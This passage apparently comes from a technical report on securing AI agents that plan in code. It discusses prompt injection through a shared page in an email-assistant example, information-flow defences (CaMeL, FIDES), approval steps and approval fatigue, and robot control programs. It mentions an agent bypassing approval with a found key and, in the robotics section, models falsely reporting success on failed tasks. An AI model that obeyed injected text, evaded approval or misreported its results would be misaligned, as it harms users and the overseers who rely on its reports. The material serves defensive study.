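title = ask_reader("Which document should Priya get?", notes)
document = find_file(title)
address = find_contact("Priya")
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The first line fetches the notes and stores them as `notes`. The model that wrote the program never receives them. Next, `ask_reader` passes the notes to the second model, which returns a title. The guest's sentence may well mislead this model, but it can only return text and can't send anything. The program treats its answer as a title even if the answer is a command.

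The third line looks for a file with that title. If the second model returned a whole sentence about price lists, the search would probably find nothing and the program would stop. The fourth line looks up Priya's address in Maya's contacts. The name "Priya" comes from Maya's request, so nothing in the notes can affect who receives the email. The last line sends the document if the interpreter's checks allow it.

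If an agent with the same three abilities had read the notes and then chosen its next action, it could have sent the price list to the guest. No line in this program could do that, and a person or another program can verify this before the program runs. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) considers this an advantage over agents that decide as they go.

The protection depends on keeping untrusted text away from the planner. If Maya copies the notes into her request, the planner reads the guest's sentence and may write it into the program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that neither plan-then-execute nor code-then-execute protects against instructions in the user's own message.

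### Tracking the origin of each value

The interpreter's checks are based on information-flow control, an older technique in computer security. The software attaches a label to every piece of data and works out a new label whenever it combines two pieces. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe the method in detail for FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft.

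Each label in FIDES records whether the data are trusted and who may read them. A value that depends on several others is trusted only if all of them are, and its readers are the people who may read every one of them. If two sources have the sets of readers *R*₁ and *R*₂, the result has the readers *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂.

With the same method, the values in Maya's program would have these labels:

| Value | Depends on | Trusted? | Who may read it |
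|---|---|---|---|
| `notes` | The shared page | No | Maya, Priya, the guest |
| `title` | `notes` | No | Maya, Priya, the guest |
| `document` | `title` and the company's file | No | Maya, Priya |
| `address` | Maya's request and contacts | Yes | Maya |

The developer then writes rules for each tool. A suitable rule for email would require the decision to send and the recipient's address to come from trusted sources, but would let the attachment depend on untrusted text. A second rule would require that every recipient be allowed to read the attachment. Priya is allowed to read `document`, so the interpreter sends the email.

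Now suppose the guest's sentence makes the second model return the title of a salary file that only Maya may read. The file's label lists Maya as its only reader, so the interpreter blocks the file from being sent to Priya. The check doesn't depend on recognising the guest's sentence as an attack, so cleverer wording doesn't change the result.

However, somebody has to supply the labels and rules. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, although the recipients may have forwarded it to others. A fixed rule can also be too strict or too lenient. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes a CaMeL rule for a payment tool under which an injected instruction could still make the agent send a larger amount.

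### What the checks cost on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) is the usual benchmark for these defences. It has 97 tasks and 629 security tests, set in a simulated office, travel service, bank and Slack workspace. *AgentDyn* (2026), another benchmark, reports that CaMeL reduces the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks to nearly zero and still completes many of the tasks.

Costa and colleagues give more detailed figures for FIDES, which uses the same kind of labels, but whose model makes one tool call at a time instead of writing a program. When a tool's result contains untrusted text, the harness stores the text and shows the model only a name for it, such as `#read_emails_0`, which the model can pass to another tool. The figures therefore measure the effect of tracking where data came from, without any added effect from planning in code.

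They ran an ordinary agent and FIDES, both with GPT-4o, and switched the rules on and off. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, and what share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
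| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The rules stopped the attacks on both agents, but they made the ordinary agent much less useful. Once its model reads an email, all its later decisions count as untrusted, so the rules block most actions. FIDES keeps more of its decisions trusted by hiding the text from the model. Even so, it averages 50% over the four settings, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent without rules.

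The rules reduce task completion less when the model is stronger. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks under the rules with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Many of GPT-4o's failures came from mixing up the names of stored values or making unnecessary calls. Both models are now old, so the drop would probably be smaller with a current one.

The zeros in the table exclude 20 attacks on the ordinary agent with rules and three on FIDES that AgentDojo's own scoring counted as successful. Costa and colleagues removed these cases after inspecting them. In some, the rules had blocked the action or were designed to permit it. In others, the attack had changed the agent's text without changing its actions or revealing confidential data. Excluding the second group is reasonable in a test of whether attackers can take control of an agent, but such attacks can still deceive a user, for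 example by falsifying a summary.

### What researchers have proved

A benchmark can only show that particular attacks fail. Costa and colleagues also prove that their method can enforce explicit secrecy, which means confidential data can't flow directly into anything an attacker can see.

The proof doesn't cover what an attacker can infer from the agent's behaviour. Suppose a program checks a confidential budget and sends the guest a standard thank-you note only if the budget exceeds £1 million. The note contains no confidential data, but the guest can infer from its arrival that the budget is above that amount. Preventing this would require forbidding almost any visible action after the agent has handled confidential data, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

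Dongol instead compares an agent with an imaginary version that runs the same plan under the same checks but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an injection doesn't let an attacker learn anything from it that the attacker couldn't also have learned from the imaginary one.

In one of Dongol's examples, a user lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. A stranger gets the calendar by writing an injected instruction instead of a meeting request. Dongol doesn't count this as a leak, because a real request would have produced the same calendar. He does count it as a leak if the instruction also makes the assistant include a password reset code, because no real request would have revealed the code.

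He shows with computer-checked proofs that an agent with a fixed plan is secure in this sense if, before reading any untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool that an injection could misuse. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injected instruction causes only one extra tool call. If the agent reads the email first and loses the tools afterwards, an injected call can occur in between.

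This rule suits an assistant that only summarises email, but it would make Maya's task impossible because her assistant has to send something after reading the notes. For such tasks, Dongol analyses the two-model arrangement, in which an injection can't add an action and can only corrupt the second model's answer.

His theory excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan to compare with. For the same reason, it also excludes agents that write one code action, read the result and then write the next. The security argument for planning in code therefore applies only to programs that are complete before the agent reads anything untrusted. Most of the products and experiments described earlier let the model read results between programs.

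### Wrong data in a correct program

Maya's program can still do the wrong thing. If the guest's sentence makes the second model return the title of last year's price list, and Priya is allowed to read that file, every check passes and Priya gets the wrong document. As with the misread dates in the coffee file, the program runs without an error.

The consequences are worse when the second model writes text that other people will read. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of a plan to find a company report on the web, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can put a fraudulent message into the report, and the agent will deliver it from an address that the chief executive trusts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that a misled model drafting a reply could hide confidential information in it using invisible characters, which even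 a user who checks the draft might not notice.

A developer can reduce this risk by limiting what the second model may return. FIDES can require it to answer yes or no, or to choose from a list. A choice from *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice from eight documents at most three, which is too little to hold an instruction or a stolen file. In the design from *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, the interpreter similarly rejects any answer that doesn't match the form the program declared.

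Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that collects a month's invoices for the accounts department. A separate model processes each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can write a malicious file that gets classified as an invoice, but could achieve the same result by sending a false invoice. The malicious file can't affect how the assistant treats the other files.

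Short answers can still be wrong, and some tasks need long ones. A summary has to be free text, so the recipient should know that it comes from untrusted sources. Maya's assistant could choose from a list of the documents that Priya has permission to open, and the only remaining risk would be sending the wrong document from that list.

### When the next step depends on the text

For some requests, the model can't write the program in advance. If Maya says "do what this email asks", something has to read the email before the model can determine whether the program should book a room, change an address or send a file.

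Costa and colleagues make this distinction precise. They call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final answer, with the stored values filled in later, would solve it whatever the data contain. They call it data dependent if different data require different steps. Sending Priya the document is data independent because the steps are the same whichever title the notes contain.

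A program can handle some data-dependent tasks because it can contain branches. Suppose Maya wants a calendar entry if anyone asked for a meeting in her last three emails. The program can have the second model return yes or no, and create the entry only after a yes. A sender can influence whether an entry appears, but can't make the assistant do anything else. Costa and colleagues extend this to a short list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. This works as long as the developer or the planning model can list the possible steps beforehand.

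A request such as "Do what this email asks" doesn't list the actions the agent should take. Many tasks in AgentDojo's banking environment likewise require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocked most of these tasks, as Costa and colleagues intended. The user has asked the agent to obey text that somebody else wrote, and the rules can't distinguish a genuine instruction in the file from an injected one because both come from the same untrusted source.

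Few AgentDojo tasks need a plan that changes along the way, which makes the defences look better than they are. *AgentDyn* counts only six of the 97, and argues that agents can look secure on the benchmark simply by sticking to their first plan. Costa and colleagues use a broader definition and classify over 40% of the bank and Slack tasks as data dependent, but only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks.

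An agent may also have to change its plan when the results it reads are harmless. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* gives the example of a coding agent that runs tests and fixes whatever fails. The agent can't write a fix until it has read the error message, and each fix may produce a new error. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest adding a step in which the planner revises the plan after a failure. But a planner that reads the error message is no longer isolated from outside text, so some of the original risk returns. That risk is acceptable if the agent works in a sandbox that contains nothing confidential and can't send data out, but not if the agent has access to a user's mailbox.

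*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, an agent that writes its program before visiting a site and uses a model without tools for jobs such as classifying reviews. The program needs reliable functions for operating the site, such as one that searches an online shop. An agent that has to find the right button on an unfamiliar page must read the page before deciding what to do.

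For errands with predictable steps, such as Maya's, a program that is written in full before it runs and checks where its data came from is safer than an agent that chooses each action after reading the last result, whether that agent uses code or fixed tools. Letting a model read strangers' text and then write unrestricted code is the most dangerous arrangement, and an assistant with access to private email shouldn't work that way. If the steps vary but the developer can list them, it is enough to let the model choose from a few fixed tools.

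For an open-ended request like "do what this email asks", a model without tools can summarise the email's requests, and Maya can then say in her own words what she wants done. Because this new instruction comes from her, the assistant can write a program for it without reading the email again. This takes more of her time, and the summary could mislead her, but she has a chance to notice that an email about lunch includes a request for the company's price list.

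## Refunds, payments and records: actions that need approval

Maya's assistant might send one wrong document, but a customer service agent that can issue refunds might pay hundreds of people who are owed nothing, even if nobody attacks it.

Suppose a broadband company's network fails for a day in part of Leeds, and a manager asks the agent to refund £20 to every customer who lost their connection. With fixed tools, the agent can refund one customer, read the result and move on to the next. If it plans in code, it might write this program:

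```python
for customer in list_customers(city="Leeds"):
    if customer["plan"] == "fibre":
        issue_refund(customer["id"], amount=20)
```

The program pays every fibre customer in the city. If there are 500 of them and 50 are connected through an exchange that kept working, the company pays £1,000 in total to people whose service had no fault. The program sends all the refunds before the model or the manager sees a result.

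### Two wrong refunds or fifty

If 10% of the 500 customers on a refund list are there by mistake, a program that runs to the end makes 50 wrong refunds.

An employee could watch the agent issue the refunds one at a time and stop the run when she notices a wrong one. If she notices each wrong refund with probability *d* just after the agent makes it, the agent makes an average of 1/*d* wrong refunds before she stops it, provided the list is long. If she notices half of them, that is 2 instead of 50. More exactly, the average is (1 − (1 − *d*)^*qn*)/*d*, because the list may end before she notices anything.

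These numbers are only an illustration. They depend on her attention staying constant and on the harness making the agent wait after each refund, which fixed tools alone don't guarantee.

A preview of the whole list can do better than both methods. The program selects the customers but doesn't pay them, and the employee reads the list. If she notices one wrong name, she sends the list back for correction before any money has moved. The wrong refunds go out only if she misses all 50, which has a probability of (1 − *d*)^50. The table shows the average number of wrong refunds:

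| Chance of noticing each wrong refund | One at a time | Program without review | Program with a preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 50 | Almost 0 |
| 5% | 18.5 | 50 | 3.8 |

The figures in the preview column depend on the employee reading all 500 rows with equal care and tracing one wrong name to the faulty condition in the program. If the 50 mistakes had unrelated causes and she crossed out only the names she noticed, 25 wrong refunds would still go out at *d* = 0.5. Checking refunds one at a time would be no better in that case, because she would have to restart the run after each discovery and the agent would have made all 50 wrong refunds by the end.

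The preview must also show why each customer is on the list. A row with a customer number and "£20" looks the same whether the refund is right or wrong. If the program includes the length of each customer's outage and groups the rows by exchange, the employee can see that 50 customers are listed with an outage of zero minutes. Code is good at producing this kind of summary, so planning in code can make the review easier.

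### How Code Mode began to pause for approval

An approval step makes the agent stop until a person allows the next action. Adding one is easy when the agent makes one tool call at a time, because the harness can hold the call back, but harder in the middle of a running program.

In Cloudflare's Code Mode, the model writes programs that call the connected tools. Code Mode at first avoided the problem. According to a copy of Cloudflare's *Codemode* from June 2026, it left out any tool that required approval, and developers had to offer such tools through ordinary tool calls. The broadband company's agent could have used a program to find the customers, but it would have needed an ordinary tool call to pay them.

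Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, dated 24 June 2026, describes a new runtime (the software that manages the programs) that can stop a program when it reaches a call that needs approval. The runtime records the function and its arguments and ends the program without making the call. The developer's application then shows the call to a person.

If the person approves, the runtime reruns the program from the start. For calls the program had already completed, it returns the recorded results instead of repeating the calls. It then makes the approved call and continues until the program ends or reaches another call that needs approval. Nothing has to stay running while the person decides, so they can take hours. Cloudflare's *Code Mode API reference* gives 24 hours as the default age at which a clean-up function ends a waiting program.

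This method works only if the program makes the same calls in the same order, with the same arguments, each time it runs. If the model's code puts the current time in a refund's reference number, the number will change after the restart, and the runtime will stop with an error. The model can avoid this by wrapping the line in a function that records the time once.

The strict comparison also improves security, because it prevents the program from showing the employee a refund of £20 and then paying £200. Mastra, a framework for building agents, similarly recommends tying each approval to the exact tool and arguments that the reviewer saw.

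The program's recorded results can go out of date while it waits. If a colleague refunds a customer by hand during that time, the program will still have her on its list and may refund her again. The refund function should therefore check for an earlier refund immediately before it pays.

Rejecting a call ends the program but doesn't undo the calls it has already completed. If the employee approves 30 refunds and rejects the next one, the 30 customers keep their refunds. A separate rollback function goes through the completed calls in reverse order and undoes each one for which the developer has written a reversing function. Cloudflare calls this compensation and warns that the outside system may have changed since the original call. To reverse a refund, the company would have to charge the customer again.

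Cloudflare still applies the old restriction to a simpler way of connecting tools. It excludes tools marked as needing approval from that setup and directs developers to the new runtime. If a developer overlooks this, programs can't call the refund tool at all, which is inconvenient but safe. Cloudflare also still labels Code Mode as experimental.

The new runtime would stop the loop above 500 times, once for each refund. A developer can avoid this by writing a function, `issue_refunds`, that takes the whole list, and requiring approval for calls to that function. The pending call then serves as the preview because it contains the full list of refunds.

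### Which tools Anthropic recommends calling from code

Anthropic's guidance for its own version, programmatic tool calling, also supports keeping the customer search separate from the payments. It recommends the method for applying the same operation to many items, such as 20 record lookups. It advises against the method for tools that need immediate feedback from the user between calls, for short lookups, and for tasks where the model has to think about each result.

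Looking up 500 broadband customers therefore suits a program, but refunds that wait for an employee's decision don't.

Most customer service work gains nothing from code. Anthropic tested programmatic tool calling internally on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated conversations with airline, shop and telecoms customers. Scores did not change, and costs rose by about 8%. The agent makes only one or two calls per turn in these conversations, so a program has little to combine. In another internal test, on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, the method cut input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy.

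Anthropic's system also has a time limit that makes human approval awkward. A company's software could ask an employee to approve a refund while the program waits for the tool's result. But if no result arrives within about four minutes, the call fails inside the program, and Claude typically tries again. If the employee then approves the original request, the company could issue two refunds unless its software recognises the repeat.

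The `allowed_callers` setting only guides how Claude chooses to call a tool. But each request shows whether it came from a program or directly from the model, so the company's software can refuse any payment that a program requests.

### Free to read, but not to write

The developer can require approval for individual calls to outside services instead of for the whole program. Calls that only read data then run freely, while calls that change something wait for approval. This keeps most of the benefit of planning in code.

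Cloudflare describes a small system of this kind in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates*. An agent maintains a collection of documents and has two functions, one that searches the collection and one that saves a new document. The developer marks only the second as requiring approval. Asked to add a guide for new users if there isn't one, the model writes a program like this, in JavaScript:

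```javascript
const existing = await aiSearch.search({ query: "onboarding steps" });
if (existing.chunks.length === 0) {
  await aiSearch.saveDocument({ name: "onboarding.md", content: "..." });
}
```

The search runs immediately. If it finds nothing, the program pauses at `saveDocument`, and the application can show the user the name and text of the proposed document. If the user approves, the runtime saves the document without repeating the search. If the user rejects it, the program ends. The developer also wrote a reversing function, so the user can later remove a document that turns out to be wrong.

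The user sees the program's proposed change but not necessarily the reason for it. If the collection already contains a guide called "Getting started" and the search misses it, the user may approve a duplicate that looks fine. As with the refunds, the application should show the evidence behind the proposal, here the search and its results.

The program must also have no way to reach the service except through the boundary. Code Mode's sandbox ensures this by default. A program that runs in an ordinary command shell can bypass the approval step if it finds a key, as the PocketOS agent did.

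A service can also enforce approval itself, whatever agent its customer uses. Cloud 66 helps developers run applications on cloud servers. Its *Approving sensitive MCP actions* explains how it protects three of its tools. When an agent asks to delete an application, for example, the call waits until the user opens a one-time link in a browser and confirms with two-factor authentication. Cloud 66's server enforces this step, so neither the model nor a setting in the user's software can skip it. But as the Railway case shows, this helps only if the agent can't perform the same operation through a less protected route.

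Some calls that only read data should also require approval. Looking up a celebrity's phone bill changes nothing in the company's database, but it may break the law. Approval should depend on whether a call can harm someone, and whether it writes data is only a rough guide to that.

### When people approve almost everything

The main objection to approval steps is that people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, and its data from Claude Code suggest that the problem is serious. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

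Most of the commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A better measure is how often people notice a dangerous command. According to Hyrax, testers in an Anthropic experiment caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Suppose the employee in the refund example were equally inattentive. At the higher rate, she would let through about 6 wrong refunds before stopping the run, and at the lower rate, 18 or 19. She would also reach her fiftieth prompt with nine-tenths of the list left. She might be better at judging refunds than shell commands, but it would be unwise to assume that she notices half of the wrong ones.

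Anthropic first tried to reduce how often Claude Code asked for permission. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Claude Code by default asked before changing files or running most commands. Anthropic then added a sandbox where commands run without a prompt, so the user has to decide only when the agent tries to go beyond the sandbox's limits. In Anthropic's internal use, this reduced permission prompts by 84%.

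That figure counts prompts and doesn't show whether people read the remaining 16% more carefully. A sandbox also takes work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that developers have to configure it for each new capability. A sandbox also can't remove the prompts for refunds, because a payment always has an effect outside it.

Anthropic's more recent answer is auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts commands into safe and dangerous) replaces most of the prompts. Hyrax and Hightower (2026) both report that it caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when agents run longer without interruption, so an independent test would be valuable. Even by Anthropic's own count, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands. A general classifier would probably also approve all 50 wrong refunds, because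 a £20 refund doesn't look dangerous unless the classifier knows which exchange failed.

Users seem to review whole plans more carefully than single commands. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts, and concludes that developers read the plans and click through the prompts. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. The difference still supports showing the employee one list instead of 500 separate requests.

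Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer single steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. This kind of supervision can work for a coding task that lasts 40 minutes, but not for a refund program that finishes in a few seconds.

The company can combine a few strict limits on refunds with a small number of approvals. The payment function might pay £20 automatically if the network's fault log lists the customer's exchange and the customer has had no other refund for that day. An employee would then review only the exceptions and the total. If the total came to £10,000 when the engineers had counted 450 affected customers, the employee could see that something was wrong without checking individual names.

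### When a fixed workflow is better

Once the company has written those rules into the payment function, the model has little left to plan. A fixed workflow, in which developers set the order of the steps in advance, is then often the better design.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes an example workflow for expense claims that checks that the amount is greater than zero, waits up to seven days for a person to approve the claim, and then processes it. Developers can add a reminder after four hours and pass the claim to a manager after 24. They can also require several approvers and refuse a second approval from the same person. A workflow can wait for months, whereas Code Mode waits only until a limit the developer sets.

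A workflow suits tasks with a few known operations. An expense claim always needs a check, a decision and a payment, so having a model write a new program for each claim would add a source of error with no benefit.

A fixed workflow also suits rules that must apply identically to everyone. If customers are entitled to £20 after four hours without a connection, the rule should work the same way whichever day they complain. A program the model writes on Thursday may count the four hours differently from one it wrote on Monday. If a workflow contains an error, the company can work out whom it affected, because the same rule applied to everyone.

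Lastly, a workflow helps when the company has to explain each decision. Cloudflare's example records who approved or rejected a claim, when and why. A model-written program can also provide a good explanation, because its code shows which condition selected a customer. But the company has to keep the program, the data it used and the name of the person who approved it. By default, Cloudflare's runtime keeps only about 50 finished runs, so a company that must answer complaints a year later needs to store these records elsewhere.

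A workflow can't deal with cases nobody foresaw. For example, a customer may write that the fault also cut off her father's medical alarm, which a rule about £20 doesn't cover. The agent can still read such messages, collect the account details and pass them to an employee. For ordinary claims, it can fill in the form that starts the workflow. In both cases, the workflow or a person controls the payment.

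### Patient records and the EU's oversight duty

Mistakes in patient records are harder to correct than wrong refunds. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to merge thousands of duplicate records that an import created. If the agent's program matches patients by name and date of birth, it will occasionally combine the records of two different people, and a patient who is allergic to penicillin may then appear not to be.

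The hospital may be able to separate the merged records again, but a doctor could have prescribed penicillin in the meantime. Checking a sample of merges afterwards is therefore not enough, even though it might be acceptable for £20 refunds. The agent also shouldn't be free to read every patient's history just to compare names and dates.

The program is safer if it works on a copy of the records containing only the fields it needs for matching, and lists proposed merges with the evidence for each. It can separate pairs that share a unique patient number from pairs that only look similar, so that staff spend their time on the doubtful ones. After staff approve a merge, a fixed tool carries it out and keeps both original records.

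EU law may also require human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which is close to what Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

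Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. But a hospital would struggle to argue that it effectively oversees a program that changes thousands of records before anyone can press the stop button. Approval prompts might not satisfy the duty either if staff accept 97% of them, unless the hospital can show that staff notice bad merges.

The duty applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. An agent that issues broadband refunds would not normally qualify. For patient records, the classification depends on the system's purpose. Software that prioritises patients for emergency care is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and AI in a medical device can also qualify if an outside body must assess the device. An agent that only removes duplicate records may well not be high-risk, even though it could cause serious harm.

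The duty doesn't apply yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules in a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Hospitals that buy an agent now will probably still be using it on those dates, and building in a preview and an approval step from the start is easier than adding them to programs that already write directly to the records.

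## Laboratory experiments and robots

When an agent's code moves a robot arm or heats a sample, the effects often can't be undone. A dropped glass stays broken, and a scientist who has used up a rare sample can't repeat the experiment on it. By contrast, if an agent merges two patients' records by mistake, a hospital that keeps the originals can separate them.

Trial and error is also less practical with robots. An agent that repairs software can run its tests hundreds of times in an afternoon, but a failed attempt with a robot wears the machine. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes a coding agent that studies a simulated arm's attempts at a task and rewrites the arm's control program between them. The agent went through 20 versions of the program on the hardest of its three tasks. A simulator can reset the scene instantly, but on a real table a person might have to put the objects back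 every time.

The program also depends on cameras and sensors, whose readings can be late, inaccurate or incomplete. For instance, a gripper that closes around a cup may hide it from the camera. Even an arm that moves to the right position can injure a person whose hand is in the way.

*Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code from images and text, attributes the difficulty to a mismatch between code, which is discrete and symbolic, and physical action, which is continuous, partly random and sensitive to calibration and contact. A program can therefore finish without an error even if the robot has dropped the cup it was holding.

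### Programs that call cameras and motors

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a language model could control robots by writing short programs. The researchers, who worked at Google, prepared perception functions, which found objects in camera images and returned their positions, and movement functions, which drove the robot. The prompt listed these functions and gave a few example instructions with matching code.

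When asked to move a drink can a bit to the right, the model wrote a program that positioned the gripper's fingers on either side of the can, closed the gripper, moved it 10 centimetres and opened it again. Nobody had written a function for "a bit to the right". The software checked each program before running it and rejected any that would load other libraries or run text as code.

The researchers measured success using a simulated arm with coloured blocks and bowls, running 50 trials per task. On unfamiliar instructions, the programs completed 80.0% of tasks with several steps and 62.0% of tasks that required exact positions, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line. CLIPort, a model trained on 30,000 demonstrations to output movements directly, completed almost none of these. But on familiar instructions, CLIPort completed 97.3% of the tasks that required exact positions, compared with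 89.3% for the programs. The researchers also ran programs on real robots but didn't report success rates for those runs.

Wang and colleagues designed CodeAct to adjust to new observations better than systems in which a model writes a program to control a robot. They also criticised those systems for relying on control functions that people had specified in advance. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their robots are limited to what the perception functions can describe and the movement functions can do. The complaint about new observations is only partly fair, because a program can include a loop that reacts to a sensor, though only to events that the model anticipated when it wrote the program.

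CodeAct's robot data came from ALFWorld, a text-only simulator of household tasks. An agent in ALFWorld has to search for objects such as cups, but the simulator leaves out the physical difficulty of handling them, such as gripping a wet cup.

### How often code-writing agents succeed

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these systems depend on the prepared functions. Twelve models attempted seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and wiping up a spill. They first had convenient functions for each task and then only basic ones, such as a function that calculates the joint angles for a given gripper position. The models succeeded less often as the convenient functions were removed.

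With only the basic functions and one attempt, no model matched the programs that experienced robotics researchers had written, which succeeded in 88.5% of trials on average. The researchers had an advantage because they could test and debug their programs first. When Fu and colleagues let an improved agent revise its code during the task, it did about as well as the human programs, or better, on four of the seven tasks.

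The models were less successful when they received raw camera images after each attempt than when they received only the text output from their programs. A written description of what had changed in the scene made them more successful than text output alone.

The main alternative is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements directly. Developers train it on recordings of robots at work. Fu and colleagues compared three such models with their improved agent on 30 simulated tasks, after either swapping the positions of objects or changing the instruction so that it named a different object. These are averages over three groups of tasks:

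| System | Objects swapped | Instruction changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (movements) | 0% | 0% |
| π0 (movements) | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 (movements) | 25% | About 1% |
| CaP-Agent0 (code) | 20% | 16% |

The agent that wrote code did better with new instructions, while π0.5 did slightly better when only the positions changed. Both failed at least three-quarters of the time, which is too often to be of much use in a kitchen.

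Results on a real arm were better, but the tasks were much simpler. Programs written by a small model with extra training in simulation lifted a cube in 84% of 25 trials and stacked one cube on another in 76%. Programs written by human experts succeeded in 92% and 84%. Without the extra training, the model's programs succeeded in 24% and 12%.

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 25 simulated tasks with a two-armed robot. The models had to work out positions from ordinary camera images, without a depth sensor or a separate program for recognising objects. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73.3% of its 75 attempts and Claude Opus 5 in up to 49.3%, depending on the harness. The other six models succeeded in 20% or less.

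In some failed attempts, the robot completed the movements that the code requested but, for example, dropped the object or placed it slightly off target. A separate program checked the physical result without revealing it to the agent, so the researchers could compare it with the agent's report. Astra wrongly reported success in 3 of its 20 failures, and Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 with the harness in which it scored highest. A developer therefore needs an independent check of the result, such as a scale under the tray where the cups should end up.

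### A cup that slips halfway

Suppose a robot has to move six cups from a table to a tray, and the model writes this program:

```python
for cup in find_objects("cup"):
    move_gripper_to(cup)
    close_gripper()
    move_gripper_to(tray)
    open_gripper()
print("All cups are on the tray")
```

The third cup slips out of the gripper halfway to the tray. The arm continues to the tray, opens its empty gripper and goes back for the fourth cup. At the end, the program prints that all the cups are on the tray. If the fallen cup rolled into the fifth one, the arm may also miss that cup or knock it over, because the program looked for the cups only once, at the start.

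A safer program replaces the line that carries the cup to the tray:

```python
    for point in short_steps(cup, tray):
        move_gripper_to(point)
        if not holding_object():
            stop_arm()
            raise RuntimeError("Cup lost on the way to the tray")
```

The function `short_steps` divides the route into points 2 centimetres apart, and `holding_object` reads a pressure sensor in the gripper. If the arm moves at 20 centimetres a second, the program checks the grip ten times a second. The program can't save a cup that falls 30 centimetres, because the cup hits the table in about a quarter of a second, but it can stop the arm within a few centimetres and pass the error to the model.

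The model couldn't do this check itself. Even the fastest agent that Lyu and colleagues tested took a median of nearly eight minutes per attempt, and they note that waiting for the model limits any task in which timing matters. The following table gives rough times for the decisions involved:

| Decision | Time available | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten the grip when the cup starts to slide | Thousandths of a second | The gripper's built-in controller |
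| Stop when the arm touches a person | Thousandths of a second | A safety system that the agent's code can't change |
| Stop carrying when the gripper is empty | About a tenth of a second | The program |
| Find the remaining cups again | A second or two | The program, before each new cup |
| Pick up the fallen cup or call someone | Seconds to minutes | The model or a person |

The last decision shouldn't be automatic. A loop that keeps trying until the gripper holds a cup works well with plastic, but if a glass cup broke, the loop would keep pushing the gripper into the pieces.

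If the pressure sensor wrongly reports an empty gripper in 1% of checks, and these errors are independent, a 40-centimetre route with 20 checks has a 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18% chance of a false alarm. Stopping only after two empty readings in a row would reduce the chance to about 0.2%, but the arm would then travel another 2 centimetres before reacting to a real slip.

If a robot's fixed tools don't check the grip, planning in code can be safer than choosing one tool at a time, because the code can check the grip before the gripper moves. An agent that calls `move_gripper_to(tray)` and waits for the result finds out too late that the gripper is empty. The best place for the check is inside the movement function, where the model can't leave it out.

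### Obstacles that the prompt mentions

A program can move the cup successfully and knock over a bottle on the way. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeHarness*, gave a coding agent 32 simulated tasks, each with an obstacle that the robot was not allowed to touch. The agent planned the movements in code and called a trained vision-language-action model for the final grasp. The researchers ran each task ten times and counted a collision if the obstacle moved by more than a millimetre:

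| System | Completed the task | Avoided the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 26.2% | 11.3% |
| π0.5 | 57.8% | 17.1% |
| Coding agent with GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| The same agent with SafeHarness | 81.2% | 91.9% |

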